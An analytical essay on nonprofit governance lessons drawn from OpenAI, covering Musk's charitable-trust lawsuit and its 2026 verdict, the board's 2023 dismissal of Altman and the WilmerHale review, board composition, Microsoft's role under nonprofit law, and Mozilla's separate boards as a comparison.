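Elon Musk's claim was narrower and closer to the one Takagi's donor might bring. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, arguing that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust that his gifts created. A gift can create such a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that the donations came with no conditions.

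The evidence that a trust existed was mixed. In September 2017 Musk wrote to his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying, and told them to continue "as a nonprofit" or do something on their own. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But Musk had already given much of the money by then, and he had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" in March 2025, when she declined to halt OpenAI's restructuring. In January 2026 she sent the question to trial.

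Her January order helped donors in general. OpenAI had argued that Musk had no right to sue, partly because much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors legally own the money once a donor has paid it in. She ruled that he could sue, relying partly on an earlier California case in which a court let a donor sue over the terms of a UCLA professorship in heart and chest surgery. Takagi does not say who could sue his fictional board, but under her reasoning the bereaved parent could do so without waiting for the attorney general.

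Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, which left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. The jury heard three weeks of testimony. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, its nine members found that he had sued too late, so they decided neither claim, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

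Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so the cut-off for that claim was 5 August 2021, according to The American Bazaar. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. OpenAI replied that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. According to the court order, there was still a cap in 2023, though a looser one. Microsoft could take up to $60 billion, and from 2025 that limit would rise by 20 per cent a year, doubling in about four years.

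Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. The jury did not have to decide whether he was right, because it ruled only on whether Musk had sued in time. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive", but it left open whether Musk's gifts had created a trust and whether anyone had breached it.

The court did not rule on damages either. The verdict arrived when Musk's expert was an hour into his testimony. He had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, roughly 3,500 times what Musk gave. Takagi warned that charitable work can become worth far more than it cost, and OpenAI is a very large example. But it does not follow that one donor's gifts produced all that value.

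Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when someone should have known about a breach. If he won on that point, there would probably be a second trial, in which a jury might finally have to decide whether his donations came with conditions.

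## Board composition and the lessons for other nonprofits

Most listeners of *Nonprofit Radio* run ordinary charities, and Takagi used episode 670 to draw lessons for them. The show's description lists good governance, proper documentation, gift acceptance and commercial co-ventures, but does not include his advice on each. The Nonprofit Law Blog has general guides to the first three subjects, some of them by Takagi. These guides do not mention OpenAI, so the comparisons with it here are inferences.

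### Gifts and commercial co-ventures

A gift acceptance policy tells a charity's staff which gifts to take, which to examine first and which to refuse. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Important Considerations for your Nonprofit's Gift Acceptance Policy* lists cash, easily sold securities and unrestricted bequests as gifts to take. Land needs examining because it may come with a mortgage or hazardous waste. The charity might refuse money from donors whose aims contradict its own, as an environmental group might refuse an oil company's money. The guide also warns against gifts for very narrow activities that are expensive to carry out.

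That last warning applies to the charity in Takagi's anti-vaping story, whose restricted gift paid for a film but not for its distribution. Under a policy, before the charity accepted the money, someone would have had to ask who would pay for distribution.

OpenAI would have benefited from written terms for its early gifts, since it later had to argue in court about whether Musk's donations came with conditions. *Musk's Lawsuit Ponders if Nonprofit Governance Can Protect a Social Mission* (Leff, 2024) argues from the donor's side that if Musk did not want independent directors to decide how open the technology should be, the founding documents should have said so clearly. But a gift policy would not have covered Microsoft's billions, which were an investment. The directors would have had to ask separately what Microsoft wanted and whether OpenAI could manage without it.

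A commercial co-venture is a sales promotion in which a company promises to donate to a charity when customers buy something. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) gives the example of $1 for every shoe purchase. The company keeps the rest of the price, and the charity has no stake in the company or say in how it operates. Many states regulate these promotions because the charity's name helps to sell the product. A company may have to register in up to seven of them, according to Venable. In California, according to DPF Law's *Supporting Non-Profits through Cause-Related Marketing*, the company can't advertise the donation until it has a written contract with the charity.

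Adler & Colvin (2012), a law firm for nonprofits, suggests that a charity ask whether it will receive part of a business's profits and whether any donations depend on another company's sales. OpenAI's nonprofit would have answered yes to the first question because it had a right to profits above the investors' caps. But it was an owner and the manager of the business, so OpenAI was a joint venture, not a co-venture. Takagi probably covered both arrangements because each ties a charity's reputation to a for-profit company.

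### What to record before dismissing a chief executive

Minutes are a board's official record of its decisions. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Board Meeting Minutes* says they should show who attended, whether the directors had notice of the meeting or waived it, whether enough directors were present to vote, and what the board decided. For important decisions, it suggests adding the alternatives the board considered, any votes against, and the names of directors who stayed out of the discussion or did not vote. It advises against a transcript, since a court or an employee may read it later. The board can keep sensitive details about an executive in a separate confidential file and give only the topic in the minutes.

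Before a board dismisses its chief executive, its records should show what evidence the directors had, whether they considered a warning or leave, and who would take over. If the chief executive is also a director, the records should show that he or she did not vote. Blue Avocado's *Firing the Executive Director* adds that the board should investigate first and consult a lawyer who knows nonprofit and employment law, and that it might let the executive resign.

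OpenAI's directors had plenty of written evidence. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), a blog post on his testimony in Musk's lawsuit. When asked what he had thought the board should do, Sutskever answered "Termination". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Murati and Toner had also been documenting Altman's conduct. Yet the directors were reluctant to explain the dismissal, even when Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain it or resign, or else the executive team would quit.

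Legal caution may account for some of this. A California board can remove a director without stating a cause, and in the Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation Law* in August 2026, Takagi advised against listing any reasons in the minutes. A stated cause gives the director something to contest in court, possibly as defamation. His advice does not apply directly here, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and dismissing an executive is different from removing a director.

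Even so, the directors got the disadvantages of both approaches. They invited a dispute by publicly accusing Altman of a lack of candour, but gave no examples that might have persuaded the staff.

### The WilmerHale review and Toner's account

In December 2023 two of the new directors, Taylor and Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the report itself.

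The review concluded that a breakdown of trust led to Altman's firing. According to OODAloop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that its concerns were not about product safety or security, or the company's finances. Best of AI, a news digest, adds that the directors had acted within their discretion. But *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that they did not realise the dismissal would "destabilize" the company and did not let Altman respond to their concerns.

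The summary also said that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Thurrott's *Sam Altman Rejoins an Expanded OpenAI Board of Directors* took this to mean that the board had been wrong to dismiss him. That goes too far, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing compels it to. The review was also not very independent of its client, since Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Outsiders can't check the findings without the report.

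Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. According to PYMNTS, she said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two years later, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit, she again said the board had learned of the launch on social media.

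Toner's account and the review both describe a loss of trust, and they differ mainly on whether it justified dismissal. Taylor said the dispute had not arisen from concerns about product safety, while Toner complained that the directors could not trust what Altman told them about safety. If Toner is right, dismissal was a reasonable response, because the directors could hardly meet their duty of care while the chief executive misled them.

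Her account also helps to explain why the directors gave Altman no warning, since he might have used the time to rally staff and investors against them. It does much less to explain what followed, because the directors did not need Altman's help to prepare an explanation for 750 employees or consider how Microsoft would respond. Both readings therefore seem partly right. The directors may well have lacked information they were entitled to, but they still handled the dismissal badly.

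Some of Takagi's general advice might have helped OpenAI's board earlier. In an undated post about another *Nonprofit Radio* episode, on building a better board, he notes that traditional advice discourages contact between directors and staff because directors may start to micromanage. He thinks facilitated discussions between them can strengthen an organisation. Toner described Altman as the board's main source of information about the company. Regular meetings with other executives would have given the directors a way to check what he told them, and might have shown them how loyal the staff were to him.

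### The size of the board and its replacement

Takagi does not think there is one best size for a board. In the same post on the Nonprofit Law Blog, he suggests that fewer than five directors may not be ideal for most smaller, established charities, and that on a board of more than 20, some directors may not be able to participate fully. He thinks who the directors are matters more than how many there are.

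The four directors who acted against Altman were the smallest majority of a board of six, so if majority rule applied, losing one vote would have blocked the decision. A larger board might have coped better with Sutskever's change of mind and might have included someone who had managed a corporate crisis, but it might also never have agreed to dismiss Altman.

The board that took Altman back was even smaller, with three members, all white men (Fortune, 2023). Several leading women in AI told *Wired* that they would refuse a seat because they feared being tokens. Takagi advises boards to seek greater racial diversity and to understand why it matters to their mission. That connection was fairly clear for OpenAI, whose mission was to benefit all of humanity.

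In March 2024 the board grew to seven members. Altman returned, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Five of the seven had not been on the board when it dismissed Altman.

### Whether Microsoft's part broke nonprofit law

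Musk alleged that Altman had hand-picked the new directors and that the change, made under pressure from Microsoft, had destroyed the checks on OpenAI. Leff, who teaches tax and nonprofit law at American University, concluded that it probably had not broken federal nonprofit law. His reasoning depends on the difference between the rule against private benefit and the stricter rule against private inurement, which covers excessive gains by insiders who can influence a charity.

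Altman was an insider because he was chief executive and a director. If he got too good a deal from the for-profit company, the IRS could revoke the charity's exemption, or penalise him and any directors who knowingly approved the deal. Microsoft was an investor without formal control, so its profits could only be private benefit, not inurement. That makes the IRS's control test for joint ventures relevant.

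Leff thought OpenAI did well on that test. The directors had dismissed Altman even though Microsoft obviously objected, which Leff called "the clearest evidence that the structure was proper". Most of the new board's directors would still have no financial interest in the business, so it should pass too, even if Musk was right about who had picked them.

Because the same directors reversed their decision almost at once, Leff asked whether the test looks too much at who formally sits on the board and too little at who has the power. He also acknowledged that the directors may simply have changed their minds about what was best for OpenAI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, instead credits Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force" with reinstating Altman, and suggests that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments.

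Later events gave some support to that worry. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control far more capable AI, resigned and said that management had not given his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team, Fortune reported. The directors may have had good reasons for allowing this, but checking only whether they have money at stake would not show whether they did.

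Leff remained optimistic about charities that control businesses and saw no obvious failing in the law, though he thought the IRS or a state attorney general might look into inurement. His answer on Microsoft explains the rules persuasively. But a director with no financial interest in a company can still owe their board seat to its chief executive, and the control test, as he describes it, does not address this.

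### Mozilla's separate boards

Dave's *Wired* article, to which Takagi gave only general background, described a different arrangement at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's for-profit companies have their own boards. According to Mozilla, the charitable Mozilla Foundation chooses the directors of its main subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation. Mitchell Baker, who long chaired Mozilla, explained that the corporation's directors answer to the foundation as its only shareholder. They support and guide the managers but do not run the company.

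With a similar arrangement, OpenAI could have had one board to supervise the business and another to decide whether that board was serving the mission. The company's board would normally have dealt with complaints about Altman first. The charity could have replaced that board if it failed, without managing the aftermath of a dismissal itself. This might have made a sudden dismissal less likely, but the charity's directors would have had even less access to the information Toner said they lacked.

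Mozilla has had to work on that problem. Mark Surman, who ran the foundation for 15 years, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era* that Mozilla was adding directors who would also sit on the boards of its companies. He sits on the boards of both the foundation and the corporation. Mozilla is an easier case than OpenAI because the corporation has no outside shareholders who could press for a different decision.

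### OpenAI's two boards since 2025

OpenAI now has two boards as well. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, governs OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, whereas Mozilla says some of its directors serve on more than one of its boards.

The overlap may help with Toner's complaint, because the foundation's directors see what the company's board sees. But the overlap also makes them poor judges of the company, since they would have to review their own decisions. If the foundation ever wanted to remove the company's directors, most of its own directors would be voting on their own removal.

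In September 2026 OpenAI appointed AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a director. He had previously led work at the company on making language models behave as intended. He should be better able than most directors to notice gaps in a report on safety testing, but he will still depend on the company to supply the report.
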